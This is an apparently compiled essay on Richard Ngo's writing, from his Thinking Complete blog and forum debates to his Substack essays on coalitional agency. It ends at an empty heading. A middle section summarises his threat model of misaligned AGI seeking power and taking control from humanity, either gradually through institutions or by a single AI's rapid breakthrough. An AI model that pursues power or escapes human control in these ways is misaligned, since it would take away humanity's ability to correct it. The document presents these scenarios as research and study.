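# Richard Ngo's writing, from the blog Thinking Complete on Blogger to Substack

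## The blog on Blogger and its early essays on philosophy and rationality

Thinking Complete is the personal blog of Richard Ngo, a researcher and essayist on artificial intelligence. Ngo hosted it on Blogger, Google's free blogging service, at thinkingcomplete.blogspot.com, and wrote about philosophy, rationality and politics as well as AI. Several essays also appeared on public forums, where other researchers disputed them at length. He later published essays and fiction on the newsletter platform Substack.

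Ngo studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford and then took a master's in machine learning at Cambridge, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him on *The 80,000 Hours Podcast* in late 2022. He became a research engineer on DeepMind's safety team for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do well across a wide range of intellectual tasks. He then spent a year on a Cambridge PhD about the analogy between AI development and the evolution of human intelligence, and dropped it in 2021 to research AI governance at OpenAI. By the time Filan (2022) interviewed him for *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he had also designed a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. Ngo told Wiblin that he kept moving towards whatever gap in the field looked biggest, first technical work, then the unclear concepts underneath it, then governance. He has since resigned from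 OpenAI, according to the podcast notes for Manifold's *Dreamers and Doomers*. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as an independent researcher on multi-agent intelligence.

Three forums recur in the blog's history. LessWrong is a public forum on rationality and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, founded it in March 2009 with his earlier blog posts as the first material, according to the EA Forum's article on the site. Only alignment researchers can post on the Alignment Forum, and their posts there also appear on LessWrong. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

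The date of the blog's first post is unknown. The earliest post with a confirmed month is "Realism about rationality", whose URL dates it to September 2018, so Ngo had started the blog by then and perhaps well before. His EA Forum profile lists the blog's address, and his early posts and comments on the forum cover virtue ethics, democracy, careers in AI policy, the arguments for AI safety and the science of sleep (he had written a summary of the book *Why We Sleep*).

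One of those comments concerns multiverse-wide superrationality, the idea that a person should cooperate with similar reasoners elsewhere in a vast universe because her own choice is evidence about theirs. Ngo objected that correlation is a poor measure of similarity. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The choices of someone who always cooperates correlate perfectly with those of a trivial program that always cooperates, yet it still seems more rational for her to betray the program, since it does not reason as she does. Ngo wanted a sensible measure of similarity between agents but did not have one. His September 2018 essay is also about the worry that a formal notion may fail to capture actual reasoning.

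### Realism about rationality

In *Realism about rationality*, Ngo (2018) named a mindset that he found common among rationalists, the community around LessWrong, but did not share. The name parallels moral realism, the view that moral facts exist regardless of what anyone thinks about them. The LessWrong copy of the essay links to the blog page, which suggests that Ngo published it on the blog first.

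The essay starts by comparing momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with an exact equation and prove things about it, but biologists cannot do the same for fitness, even though they need the concept. Nobody has a short formula for deriving an organism's fitness from its traits, and Ngo does not think this is due to a lack of effort. Fitness depends on the organism's whole body, genes and surroundings, so a full account would have to describe practically all of them. A realist about rationality expects reasoning and intelligence to be like momentum, while Ngo expects them to be more like fitness.

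What hung on this was the value of a line of research called agent foundations, whose best-known home is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Researchers in that field look for a mathematical account of what a rational agent would believe and do, in the hope that it will help people build AI systems that they understand. Ngo wrote the essay to explain why he was sceptical of this work. He listed nine ideas that seem natural to somebody with the realist mindset:

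- A simple and powerful theory describes human intelligence, or intelligence in general. Ngo does not count AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its world. That is brute force, and he does not think physics is a simple description of biology either.
- There is an ideal decision theory, a single correct rule for choosing between actions.
- AGI will very likely be an agent, a system that acts in pursuit of goals.
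- The theory of knowledge rests on Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data.
- Any body of evidence fixes one right degree of belief in a claim, even for a reasoner with limited computing power.
- Aumann's agreement theorem matters for humans. The theorem concerns ideal reasoners who start from the same beliefs: once each knows the other's opinion, and both know that they know it, they cannot go on disagreeing.
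- Morality is much like mathematics, in that some kinds of moral reasoning are simply correct.
- Coherent extrapolated volition roughly makes sense. This is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want after an idealised process of reflection, and the realist expects the result not to depend much on morally arbitrary details of the process.
- Contradictory preferences or beliefs are very bad, even where nobody can see how they would lead to harm.

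Ngo did not claim that all nine are false. He was generally optimistic about describing the world with mathematics, but thought intelligence was less suited to this than most things. A person can easily accept some of the nine claims without the others, for example by expecting AGI to be an agent without thinking that morality resembles mathematics. One commenter proposed dividing the list into claims about whether there is a simple reason why certain designs for a mind are better than others, and claims about whether it is practical to talk about present-day humans in such terms.

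He offered a short positive case, more to explain his view than to defend it. He argued that intelligence is messy in humans and animals, and also in neural networks, the closest copy anyone has built. He acknowledged the objection that human brains, though messy, can handle many problems evolution never prepared them for, which seems to suggest that intelligence has a simple, general basis. He replied that an animal can also thrive in a new environment without its fitness becoming any easier to describe.

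In daily life, people do well by treating each other as consistent agents with beliefs and goals. Ngo doubted that this model could be extended to a far more intelligent being or support a moral theory. Using it that way might be like applying Newton's physics where relativity holds, which works well except in extreme cases. But Ngo suspected it was more like a caveman reasoning about outer space from his feel for thrown rocks.

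Ngo traced the essay to a conversation with a friend about morality. He had said that evolution left people with a jumble of intuitions, so it was fine to accept that they might conflict. The friend replied that one cannot just accept a contradiction, any more than one can take the hunch that 51 is prime as an axiom. Ngo thought moral views were more like tastes in food, except that people also want their moral views to be consistent, a wish that a strong enough taste may override. The friend then argued that if somebody scaled Ngo up to a vastly larger brain, the contradiction would wreck his thinking. Ngo answered that a much smarter mind could still be oddly modular, as human minds are, and that there might be no canonical way to "scale me up".

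Ngo still worried about AI despite these views. In a comment on the EA Forum, he agreed that people overstate how far individual humans are rational agents, but pointed out that some humans spend decades working towards distant and abstract goals, and manipulate others in the process. If AGI came anywhere near that, he wrote, it would be cause for significant concern.

Readers were still arguing about the essay more than a year later. The strongest reply came from Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI and used Ngo's own example against him. Demski called the essay a straw man and placed his own view closer to the fitness end of the comparison. He pointed out that biologists find fitness indispensable and don't much care how real the abstraction is. If a theory could do for rational agents what evolution did for animals, people should want it, even if its central concepts were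 untidy. Another critic went further and denied that fitness is hard to treat mathematically. Fitness is the expected number of descendants of an organism or a gene, and biologists routinely model it with mathematics. A general theory can be far simpler than anything it covers, as a theory of planets is simpler than a full description of the Earth.

The argument does seem weak here. A simple theory of fitness could exist even though no short formula gives the fitness of a particular animal, and the same goes for brains and intelligence.

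In his answer to Demski, Ngo conceded that the essay had confused two kinds of understanding, knowing how something functions and knowing its nature. People worked out how voltage, current and resistance relate before they knew that electricity is a flow of electrons, and the later discovery let them explain cases that had puzzled them. He had taken MIRI to be studying how intelligence functions, and now accepted that its researchers were trying to understand its nature. He still doubted their method, which as he saw it was to study intelligence at its limit, the perfectly rational agent. He was not sure that anyone would have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that live forever or have infinitely many children. Even now that we have the theory of evolution, "perfect fitness" makes no sense, and perfect rationality might turn out the same way. In 2020 he added a note at the top of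 the essay that restates the disagreement as one about how much people can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AGIs they are worried about.

The narrower claim is easier to defend, and Demski agreed with part of it but denied that it described his field. He wrote that agent foundations had inherited perfect rationality from the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty, and that its researchers were trying to drag the idea down to earth. His example was logical induction, a MIRI result about how a reasoner with finite computing power can keep improving its probabilities for mathematical statements. Ngo replied that if the starting point is incoherent, dragging it down to earth would not achieve much. The exchange ended with Demski's view that the starting point had already proved useful in statistics and in ordinary decisions about risk.

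The two sides may have disagreed less in practice than their rhetoric suggested. One sceptic asked Demski whether he believed the theory would arrive in time to affect real AI systems. He did not, but he thought existing ways of building AI were bad enough to make the attempt worthwhile anyway.

The phrase "realism about rationality" stayed in use after the exchange. A wiki page titled *Something like realism about rationality* lists it as a topic of debate in AI safety and credits the phrase to Ngo. The title includes "something like" because the people in the debate disagree about what exactly they disagree on. In a later comment under the essay, Ngo wrote that his position had shifted "dramatically" and that he now endorsed something very close to the realism he had criticised, though he would need to reread the post to see how close. He now thought that people should treat sociology and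 ethics much more as they treat physics.

### How democracy ends

Ngo was writing about politics within a couple of months of that essay. *How democracy ends* (Ngo, 2018) reviews the ideas of David Runciman, a Cambridge politics professor who had recently published a book of the same name. Ngo said at the start that he had not read the book and was working from a talk he had heard the month before. The blog's archive lists the post under November 2018. LessWrong's index lists a copy under 27 November with a link back to the blog, and Ngo put another copy on the EA Forum.

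Runciman argues in his book *How Democracy Ends* that if democracy fails in this century, it will fail in new ways, not as it did in the 1930s. He and Carr had presented the argument in a podcast, *How Democracy Ends*, before the book came out. The Cato Institute's reviewer, in a review also titled *How Democracy Ends*, found the writing light in places but took seriously the thesis that military coups belong to the past and that the people who subvert democracy today believe, or pretend, that they are defending it. According to *[Review and notes] How Democracy Ends*, a reader's chapter-by-chapter summary on the EA Forum, Runciman thinks the biggest threat is elected strongmen who wear democracy down while professing to support it.

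In the talk, as Ngo reports it, Runciman contrasted enormous changes in technology and population with democratic institutions that had hardly changed. This is good evidence that the institutions can survive the ordinary passage of time, but weaker evidence that they can survive a crisis, because institutions that cannot adapt may be brittle. Runciman still thought they would hold, since people in the West are much richer, better educated and older than they were a century ago. Ngo agreed that age matters most. People who are rich by historical standards can still feel poor after a recession, and education may only correlate with whatever really changes minds. But the fascist movements drew on large numbers of angry young men, and ageing countries have fewer of them. Runciman gave Japan, with its stagnant economy and decades of rule by one party, as an example of where this leads.

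Ngo challenged that picture in the questions after the talk. Japan has an unusually strong culture of conformity, and he found it hard to imagine Americans or Britons accepting slow decline so quietly. Runciman suggested that people might bypass their governments and turn their energies to the internet instead. Ngo doubted that this would last, because governments are much bigger than they used to be and would come under pressure to rein in the technology companies. That could lead to a more Chinese style of rule, with increasingly autocratic Western states leaning on those companies. They also discussed a more hopeful possibility, direct democracy over the internet. Plato objected that direct democracy would give power to the poor, the ignorant and the young, but in rich countries far fewer voters fit that description than once did. Ngo still thought it was a bad idea.

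Ngo's main disagreement was about complacency. States have always collapsed eventually, and coups are fairly common in the historical record, so he wanted extraordinary evidence before treating the modern West as an exception. The long calm since the Second World War did not persuade him, because starting the count in 1945 means choosing a period for its calm, and people are bad at anticipating disasters that nobody alive remembers. He thought few people took the danger seriously, since hardly any Americans who called Donald Trump a would-be autocrat were stockpiling food, buying foreign currency or emigrating. He concluded that their hostility was mostly partisan. That conclusion is too quick, because someone who fears the slow erosion that Runciman describes has little reason to stockpile food.

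The passage on the armed forces is better. Runciman's case depends on the population having become older and more educated, but Ngo noticed that the ranks of armies still consist mainly of young working-class men without degrees. Firepower is also more centralised than it was, which makes a coup easier. He asked readers what they knew about their own country's commanders that made them sure there would be no coup if a general narrowly lost a disputed presidential election, and admitted that he knew remarkably little himself.

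Ngo mentions AI only near the end of *How democracy ends*, where he lists unemployment caused by AI and home-printed assassin drones with facial recognition as sources of trouble, alongside antibiotic resistance and engineered diseases. He sets aside the extreme risks from technology as a separate topic. He concludes that Runciman is probably right that a slide into authoritarianism has become less likely, but that the same trends bring new dangers. He does not estimate how the two balance out, and the first commenter on the EA Forum copy asked whether the collapse of democracy was now more or less likely than before.

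## The turn to AGI and the copying of essays to forums

A cross-post is a copy of an essay, or a link to it, that the writer publishes on a second site with its own comments. Ngo had already cross-posted copies of his 2018 essays to forums, and he continued to do so as he began to write more about AGI. Readers argued with him there, and he sometimes changed his text or his mind as a result.

### Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety

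In January 2019 Ngo had just attended a conference on beneficial AGI run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. He was struck by how much people's reasons for worrying about AI varied. He had heard several of these lines of thought before, but had taken them for facets of one idea. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo (2019) separated them into six arguments, distinct in the sense that a person can believe any one without believing the others. He did not necessarily endorse them, and he admitted that they overlap. They run roughly from the most specific to the most general:

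- Maximisers are dangerous. A superintelligent AGI will act as if it is maximising a utility function, a single scale that scores every outcome. Nobody can write down a function that captures human values, and an AI that pushes hard on any other will seize control before people can correct it.
- The target loading problem. Even if people knew exactly what they wanted an AGI to do, they don't know how to make one that actually tries to do it. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, and humans ended up wanting other things.
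- The prosaic alignment problem. Developers may reach AGI without any breakthrough in understanding intelligence. Such AIs come to dominate the economy, competition punishes anyone who slows down to align them, and their decisions eventually become too complex for humans to check. Ngo took this argument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.
- The human safety problem. No human would reliably use absolute power well over the very long term, so an AI that faithfully carries out even a kind person's values is not enough. Ngo imagined running his own brain for a billion years, after which his values would very likely have drifted somewhere he would now reject.
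- Misuse and vulnerabilities. An AGI that always does its best to carry out people's intentions could still help them invent terrible weapons or set up a permanent totalitarian state. It could also wreck a huge project, such as climate engineering, through a bug.
- The argument from large impacts. In the weak version, AGI will be at least as big an economic jump as the industrial revolution, so it is worth trying to steer. In the strong version, it will make humans the second most intelligent species on the planet, and the most intelligent one will probably end up in control.

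Ngo was not sure what to make of so many arguments. More arguments usually make a conclusion more likely, but weak arguments are easy to invent. And if a field keeps its conclusion while its reasons change, its members may be arguing for something they already wanted to believe. But he also offered an analogy, which he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes. In the 1930s, before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people might have feared deliberate use, an accident, an unexpectedly large chain reaction or political upheaval. A movement against nuclear weapons could have been just as divided over its reasons and still right to worry. Ngo mainly concluded that the AI safety community was confused about the problem it faced and needed to write down its scenarios and assumptions.

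The essay *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* appears on the blog, the EA Forum and the Alignment Forum. The blog's archive lists it under January 2019, and nobody has commented on it there. On the forums, two separate discussions focused on its paragraph about changing reasons.

Wei Dai, whose writing had been the main inspiration for the human safety problem, objected on the Alignment Forum that the paragraph was unfair to the field's founders. He said that many of the supposedly newer arguments were old but had never been written up clearly. Yudkowsky had already taken seriously the idea that humans are unsafe in his work on coherent extrapolated volition, and people had feared early on that competition between many AIs would end badly. Ngo apologised, explained that he had meant the field as a whole, and promised to rewrite the passage. He then listed the shifts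 he thought had taken place over the previous decade, while warning that he was a newcomer. He thought researchers had come to worry more about loading the target and less about an AI that rewrites itself, and that more of them expected slow progress past the human level. They also took prosaic alignment more seriously, and there was now significant criticism of the mathematical case for expecting a maximiser.

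Ngo could think of three explanations: new people might have joined because of the old arguments and then replaced those arguments, the old guard might have changed their minds, or only the emphasis might have changed. He thought either of the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Wei Dai replied that any important field would show some turnover of this kind, so only an unusual amount should count as evidence. Ngo answered that he had found more than he expected, which lowered his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good". Wei Dai accepted that, since on this reading the evidence is how far the turnover exceeded Ngo's expectations.

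On the EA Forum, David Moss raised a different objection, that several lines of evidence can support one conclusion at once and that a powerful agent would probably be dangerous in more than one way. Ngo agreed that the point was not too concerning, but he noted that newer researchers thought a sudden explosion of intelligence, a key part of the argument about maximisers, was less likely. For details, he referred Moss to the exchange with Wei Dai under the Alignment Forum version. Anyone who read only the EA Forum copy would have missed the list of shifts and the three explanations.

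In a separate debate on that copy, David Rooke complained that all six arguments described AGI as an independent agent, and pointed to the researcher Eric Drexler's alternative of advanced AI as a large collection of services. Ngo was sceptical of Drexler's framework, but thought that, if accurate, it would greatly weaken the arguments about maximisers and target loading, somewhat weaken the one about prosaic alignment, and barely affect the rest. He also edited some of the phrases that had made AGI sound like an agent.

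The wording of the copies suggests their order. In his objection, Wei Dai quoted a sentence about "your conclusions" and "your reasons". When Moss quoted the same sentence on 23 January, within hours of the essay's appearance on the EA Forum, it had the softer wording about the conclusions "of a field". Wei Dai must therefore have read a version that came before the EA Forum one. The blog also has the softer wording, so Ngo either posted the essay there after the exchange or corrected it later. The blog doesn't mention Wei Dai's objection, which led to the change.

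Ngo did not add later corrections to the blog. A reader on the Alignment Forum asked how the target loading problem differed from the prosaic alignment problem, since the second seemed to be a story about how the first leads to catastrophe. Ngo replied that they were different types of thing, and that he no longer thought the essay disentangled the arguments satisfactorily. In a note at the top of the forum version, he says he now regards the arguments about maximisers, target loading and prosaic alignment, together with the strong version of the argument from large impacts, as facets of one core argument. He also no longer really thinks of the human safety problem as an AI safety problem. This is close to what he believed before the conference, and it gives him less reason to worry about the number of arguments, since he now treats four of them as one.

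### AGI safety from first principles

Ngo (2020) devoted a report, *AGI safety from first principles*, to the core argument, aiming to make the most compelling case he could that AGI might threaten humanity's existence. He was dissatisfied with existing work because the early work had little to do with modern machine learning and the later work was scattered and brief. The report began as a Google document that he circulated for comments. He published the introduction on the Alignment Forum on 28 September 2020. The full report has six parts and runs to about 15,000 words. On 21 October he posted only the introduction on the EA Forum, with a link to the rest and a list of the claims he considered newer.

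Ngo calls his case the "second species" argument. Humans control the world because intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. If they build AIs that are better at this and don't want to obey them, humanity could become the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose control of its future. The argument has four steps, and he claimed there was a significant chance that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, all four would come true.

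The first step is that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves. Ngo starts from the definition of intelligence given by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. (An earlier wording used the word only for understanding how to do a task, not for being motivated to do it.) An AI can get this ability by training on each task separately, or by learning general skills and applying them to tasks it has little experience with. His example of the second approach was GPT-3, then a new language model. He expected training on separate tasks to achieve a lot wherever data is plentiful, but not to produce a good chief executive, because there are few chief executives to learn from and nobody can simulate everything their decisions depend on. He uses "AGI" to mean an AI that generalises well enough to reach human level even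 on work like that.

A superintelligence does better than humanity could if everyone coordinated globally without help from other advanced AI. Ngo thought it hard to deny that a superintelligence is possible in principle, because transistors pass signals about four million times faster than neurons and a neural network could be far larger than a brain. He also expected superintelligence to take the form of a group of AIs, because copying a trained AI takes few resources and the copies could divide up a problem, learn from each other and improve the training of their successors.

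The second step is that these AIs will be agents with large-scale goals. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, had argued that resources and self-preservation are useful for almost any final goal, so an AI would seek power whatever it wanted. Ngo pointed out that this holds only if the AI's goals are large enough to need power and it follows the reasoning to extremes. He also found the usual theory of agents, expected utility maximisation, unhelpful for predicting what a powerful AI will do. In this theory, an agent picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale, but practically any behaviour fits that description for some choice of scale.

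He looked instead at the abilities that pursuing a goal requires. A system is more goal-directed the more it understands that it is part of the world, considers long and varied plans, and chooses between them by their outcomes, including distant and long-term ones. It also needs to be coherent, meaning united in carrying out the plan it picks, and to adapt that plan when circumstances change. These abilities come in degrees. A calculator probably has none of them, while a GPS navigator has a little, because it reroutes drivers around traffic. Humans lack coherence when they are internally conflicted, a subject that became central to Ngo's later theory of agents.

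Any goals a system has may differ from its designers' objective for it. Ngo describes an agent's goals in terms of the concepts it has, so a goal may concern a result in the world, a rule to follow or the agent's own thinking. As those concepts extend to new situations, so do the goals. Some people, for example, care about events centuries ahead, although evolution never selected them for doing so.

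One reader pressed him on this with an example from the older literature, in which an AI has the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem in mathematics, and turns the solar system into computers to do it. Ngo thought the example left out the most important part, what it means to give an AI a goal. If trainers reward an AI for solving maths problems and it never gets a chance to seize resources, it might learn to solve them by any means possible, or just by thinking. A person who wants a coffee doesn't order ten to be surer of getting one. Ngo was open about being uncertain which kind of goal training would produce, which is a large gap in the argument. He did expect economic pressure to favour more agentic AIs, because they would be more useful.

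The third step is misalignment. Ngo called an AI aligned if it tries to do what people want, even if it sometimes fails through incompetence. Human values are complex and good behaviour is hard to identify, so trainers will reward the wrong things. Training may also reward gaining influence, in which case an AI could come to want it. Ngo therefore advised treating the training objective as one of several tools for shaping what the AI wants, rather than as a statement of the goal it will end up with.

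None of this is enough to give AIs control. In the part on control, *AGI safety from first principles* compares an AGI with a modern human sent to the Stone Age, who knows far more than anyone else there but probably could not take over. An AGI's position is stronger because it can copy itself onto other machines. Ngo found two kinds of disaster most plausible. In one, which he took from Christiano, many AIs gradually gain control of companies and institutions until people cannot recover from the AIs' failures. In the other, from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, a single AI makes technological breakthroughs so fast that it can seize power alone.

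Which of these happens, if either, depends partly on speed. If raising an AGI's intelligence by δ improves the best successor it can design by more than δ, research will eventually accelerate dramatically. Ngo thought this likely in the long run but did not know when it would start. The outcome also depends on whether people can see what an AI is planning, how tightly they restrict its use, and whether governments and companies coordinate. He was not optimistic about coordination, given the record on global warming. He aimed to keep AIs aligned until they are much better than humans at safety research and then have them help align their successors, which is a more modest goal than a permanent solution.

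### MacAskill's objection and later revisions

The first readers argued with Ngo privately, in the margins of the Google document. He later copied most of the substantive threads into a separate post on the Alignment Forum. Some of the comments refer to passages he cut before publishing the report.

In *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, Ngo says the philosopher Will MacAskill worried that the report defended something few people dispute. MacAskill found it fairly uncontroversial that history will eventually become mainly the story of AI systems, with results that today's readers probably would not want. He thought the controversy that matters for people choosing between causes was over stronger claims: that the change will come within our lifetimes, that it will be fast, and that anyone can have a lasting effect on it. The classic version of the argument also includes the claim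 that a single AI will end up with more power than everyone else combined.

Ngo accepted that he was defending the weaker claim, but denied that it was uncontroversial. Some people don't picture AIs having goals separate from their users' goals, and others expect humans to keep enough power or think the right goals will be easy to instil. Still others would accept an outcome they had not hoped for, as our great-great-grandparents might accept our society. He deferred on timing to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation studying the question, and did not want his case to depend on a very fast transition.

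This is a good defence of the report's subject, but MacAskill's practical point still holds. A person can accept all four steps without knowing whether to work on the problem now. When Filan asked about timing in the March 2022 interview, Ngo was still deferring to an Open Philanthropy report, whose median date for AGI he remembered as around 2045 or 2050.

By then he had begun to revise the framework. He told Filan that he was moving away from a clean division between outer alignment (choosing a reward that expresses the right goal) and inner alignment (getting the AI to adopt that goal). He now pictured a spectrum from systems guided purely by their reward function to systems that learned from rewards but no longer refer to them at all, with real systems probably falling somewhere in between. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, a later restatement, lists his report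 among earlier presentations that framed the argument mainly as abstract principles.

### Where Ngo sent his readers

At the end of the interview, in episode 13 of his podcast AXRP (2022), Filan asked how listeners could follow Ngo's research. Ngo said the easiest way was the Alignment Forum, "where I post most of the informal stuff". He also recommended his Twitter account and the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. He did not mention Thinking Complete. The show notes link to his Alignment Forum page and his Twitter account.

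The links between copies support this. In 2018 the LessWrong copies of Ngo's essays linked back to the blog, but in 2020 the EA Forum post linked to the Alignment Forum. The forum was the main place of publication for the report, at least, and by 2022 Ngo saw it as the natural place for his informal AI research. The date of the change is less certain. The blog doesn't give the day it published the January 2019 essay, so the essay could have appeared there before or after the forum version. Filan had also asked specifically about research, and Ngo might have answered differently about philosophy or politics. He still gave the blog's address on his EA Forum profile after he had joined OpenAI.

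## Substack and the essays on agency

Ngo has two publications on Substack. Narrative Ark carries his fiction and poetry, and Mind the Future carries his essays.

In the introduction to *Stories*, a collection on LessWrong, Ngo says that he wrote the earliest of them in mid-2023 and points readers to his Substack for the rest. The Substack, Narrative Ark, probably began that year too. In late May 2026, the newsletter directory Reletter listed it as three years old, with 26 issues. Ngo values fiction because it forces him to be concrete about the future and about how people or AIs would experience it. Some of his stories are fables, and some, which he calls "AI autofiction", take the point of view of a future AI. In "Trojan Sky", children memorise rules such as keeping their eyes away from "screensnakes". In a comment, Ngo said he had imagined satellites forming a single screen across the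 sky, showing a video that infects any unmodified human who looks up. In November 2025, he announced *The Gentle Romance*, a collection of 22 stories, mostly revised from versions he had posted online (Ngo, 2025, *Book Announcement*). According to Manifold, it came out that December.

*Mind the Future* is harder to date. A June 2026 copy of its Reletter entry gives a total of 11 issues and lists the latest four, though the data seem to date from about November 2025. The oldest of the four is an essay on well-foundedness from around spring 2025. If the total is right, seven issues came before that essay, so Ngo had started the publication by then.

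No known post by Ngo announces that Thinking Complete was moving to Substack, or links either publication to the old blog. As far as the record shows, he started new publications under new names. A copy of his EA Forum profile stored in December 2025 still gave the Blogger address. It also described him as a researcher at OpenAI, which he had left by then, so he may not have updated the profile.

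The forums remained important for his essays on agency, since much of the debate about them took place there.

### From one utility function to many subagents

Ngo became interested in coalitions partly through a question about the goals of AIs. He had argued in a series of essays that as AIs become more intelligent, their goals will become more systematic, until they want only to fill the world with copies of some simple pattern. In *Coalitional agency*, he considered whether AIs might avoid this by deliberately protecting the goals they already have.

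After leaving OpenAI, Ngo made agency the centre of his research. In *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* (2025), he looked for a single mathematical framework to describe how an agent both understands and influences the world. He uses "scale-free" to mean that the theory should hold for the parts of a mind as well as for a person, a company, a country or a civilisation.

The standard candidate for a theory of agency is expected utility maximisation, which Ngo had already found unhelpful in 2020. He thinks it works well for a single choice between fixed options, but badly for an agent that learns new concepts. The theory treats beliefs and goals as separate, but real agents build both from the same concepts, so new concepts change both. Agents also learn habits by trial and error, often well before they have any idea why the habits work.

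Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, avoids some of these problems. It describes the brain as a hierarchy in which each level predicts the level below, and the lowest predicts sensory input. When a prediction fails, the brain can revise it or act to make it come true. Some predictions are so rigid that acting is easier than revising, and these are the agent's goals. The theory includes expected utility maximisation as a special case. If the agent's goals give an outcome probability p, one can treat log p as that outcome's utility. Leaving aside the value of gathering information, the agent will then pick the action with the highest expected utility.

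Ngo thinks active inference lacks an account of conflict between goals. Theorists can describe two agents bargaining or playing a game against each other, but as far as he knows, nobody can yet do this for two goals inside one active inference agent, even though the biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal in the same mind. With coalitional agency, he tries to fill this gap by describing an agent as a coalition of subagents that cooperate and compete, and that contain smaller subagents themselves. He acknowledges that the basic idea goes back at least to Marvin Minsky's 1986 book *Society of Mind*.

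### Alice, Bob and the cake

The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, if several expected utility maximisers merge into one agent that also maximises expected utility, it must maximise a weighted average of their utilities. Ngo thinks this leaves too few options for forming a coalition. He imagines Alice and Bob, who each care only about how much cake they get and value every extra slice equally. If the average gives one of them more weight, that person gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent does not care who gets it, and the smallest bribe could make it take everything from one of them.

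The problem is easy to see with some numbers, which are an illustration rather than Ngo's own. Suppose there is one cake, of which Alice gets a share x and Bob gets 1 − x. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the merged agent maximises

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x.

This keeps rising until x = 1, so a modest advantage in weight gives Alice the whole cake. If the agent maximises the product x(1 − x) instead, giving either of them the whole cake scores zero. The best choice is x = 1/2, which scores 1/4.

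The product is the mathematician John Nash's solution to a bargaining problem when both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. Maximising it breaks the rules of expected utility. Suppose Alice and Bob toss a coin for the whole cake. Each expects half a cake, so the product of their expectations is 1/4, but once the coin has landed the product is zero, whoever wins. Judged by the product, the toss is better than either of its possible results. An expected utility maximiser can never prefer a gamble to every one of its outcomes, because of the independence axiom, which is roughly that a preference between two options should survive mixing each with the same chance of a third. Ngo cites with approval Scott Garrabrant, who works on agent foundations and rejects this axiom because he thinks rational agents should be able to commit to fairness in advance.

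Ngo's own solution to the cake problem is an incentive-compatible procedure, one that each member does best by following, rather than the product. He worries about whether the members can trust each other. Whoever loses the toss has a strong reason to break the deal, and Bob can lie about what he wants, since Alice can usually find out only by asking him. Ngo's example is "I cut, you choose", in which Alice cuts the cake and Bob takes whichever piece he likes, so she does best to cut it evenly.

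Even this is less secure than Ngo suggests when tastes differ. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half vanilla, Bob wants only chocolate, and Alice likes both equally. If Alice knows what Bob wants, she can cut a piece with slightly more than half the chocolate, which Bob will take, and keep nearly three quarters of the cake. Bob still gets more than half of what he wants, but Alice has gained by exploiting what she knows about him.

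A coalition could use other procedures for other problems, such as putting each member in charge of one type of decision, picking a member at random to make each decision, or voting. Ngo thinks members should bargain over procedures rather than outcomes because they cannot settle in advance what to do in every situation, and these procedures leave them some control over decisions that nobody foresaw. He did not know of much work on this kind of bargaining.

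### Markets, auctions and votes

A procedure has no beliefs or goals of its own, so its behaviour is hard to summarise. Ngo tries to recover beliefs and goals by starting again from active inference. He defines a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals within a larger agent. Depending on how much consistency one requires, a subagent could be as narrow as the beliefs and desires about a single object or as broad as a whole ideology. The usual way to combine subagents' predictions is an average that gives more weight to confident subagents, but a subagent can game this by adjusting its answers to what it expects from the others.

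Ngo would replace the average of subagents' beliefs with a prediction market, in which subagents buy and sell shares in claims about the future. They can specialise in what they know best, and they profit from spotting contradictions in the coalition's beliefs.

Actions need a different mechanism from predictions, because a trader can profit from predicting any part of a complicated plan, but someone who wants the plan to succeed has to coordinate all of it. Ngo suggests an auction in which subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect its reward. He reasons that a rational subagent will never bid more than the reward it expects. One reader replied that it might, if misleading the others would benefit it later.

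A market can't settle bets about values, because no later event shows that a value was correct. Ngo instead prefers a random vote, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This encourages compromise. As an invented example, suppose two subagents have half the votes each, and each values its own favourite at 1, its rival's at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. If both vote for their favourites, each can expect 0.5, so both gain by agreeing to back the compromise. Ngo acknowledges that the system also gives subagents a reason to start from extreme positions to win more concessions.

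His main conjecture is that these two approaches converge. If expected utility maximisers bargained over how to make decisions together, they would often arrive at something like this system of markets, auctions and votes. The coalition's beliefs would then be the prices in its market, and its goals would be the results of its votes. His best support is work by Andrew Critch, which implies that agents who disagree about the future should bet their influence on it, so that those who predict well gain power. This resembles a prediction market, but it is far from proving the whole conjecture. Ngo called the work "vague and tentative" and asked for collaborators with strong mathematical skills.

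The project also reflects a change in Ngo's view of agent foundations, the field he had criticised in 2018. A reader remembered that Ngo had included it in his AGI safety course only as a compromise. Ngo replied that he had been thinking of it as the study of reasoners with unlimited computing power, which he still did not find very relevant, but had become more optimistic about it as the study of how idealised agents interact. He later wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that an organisation called Resolution had offered him a job doing agent foundations research, then withdrew the offer out of concern that his political opinions would make it harder to hire other researchers.

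### Would the coalition last?

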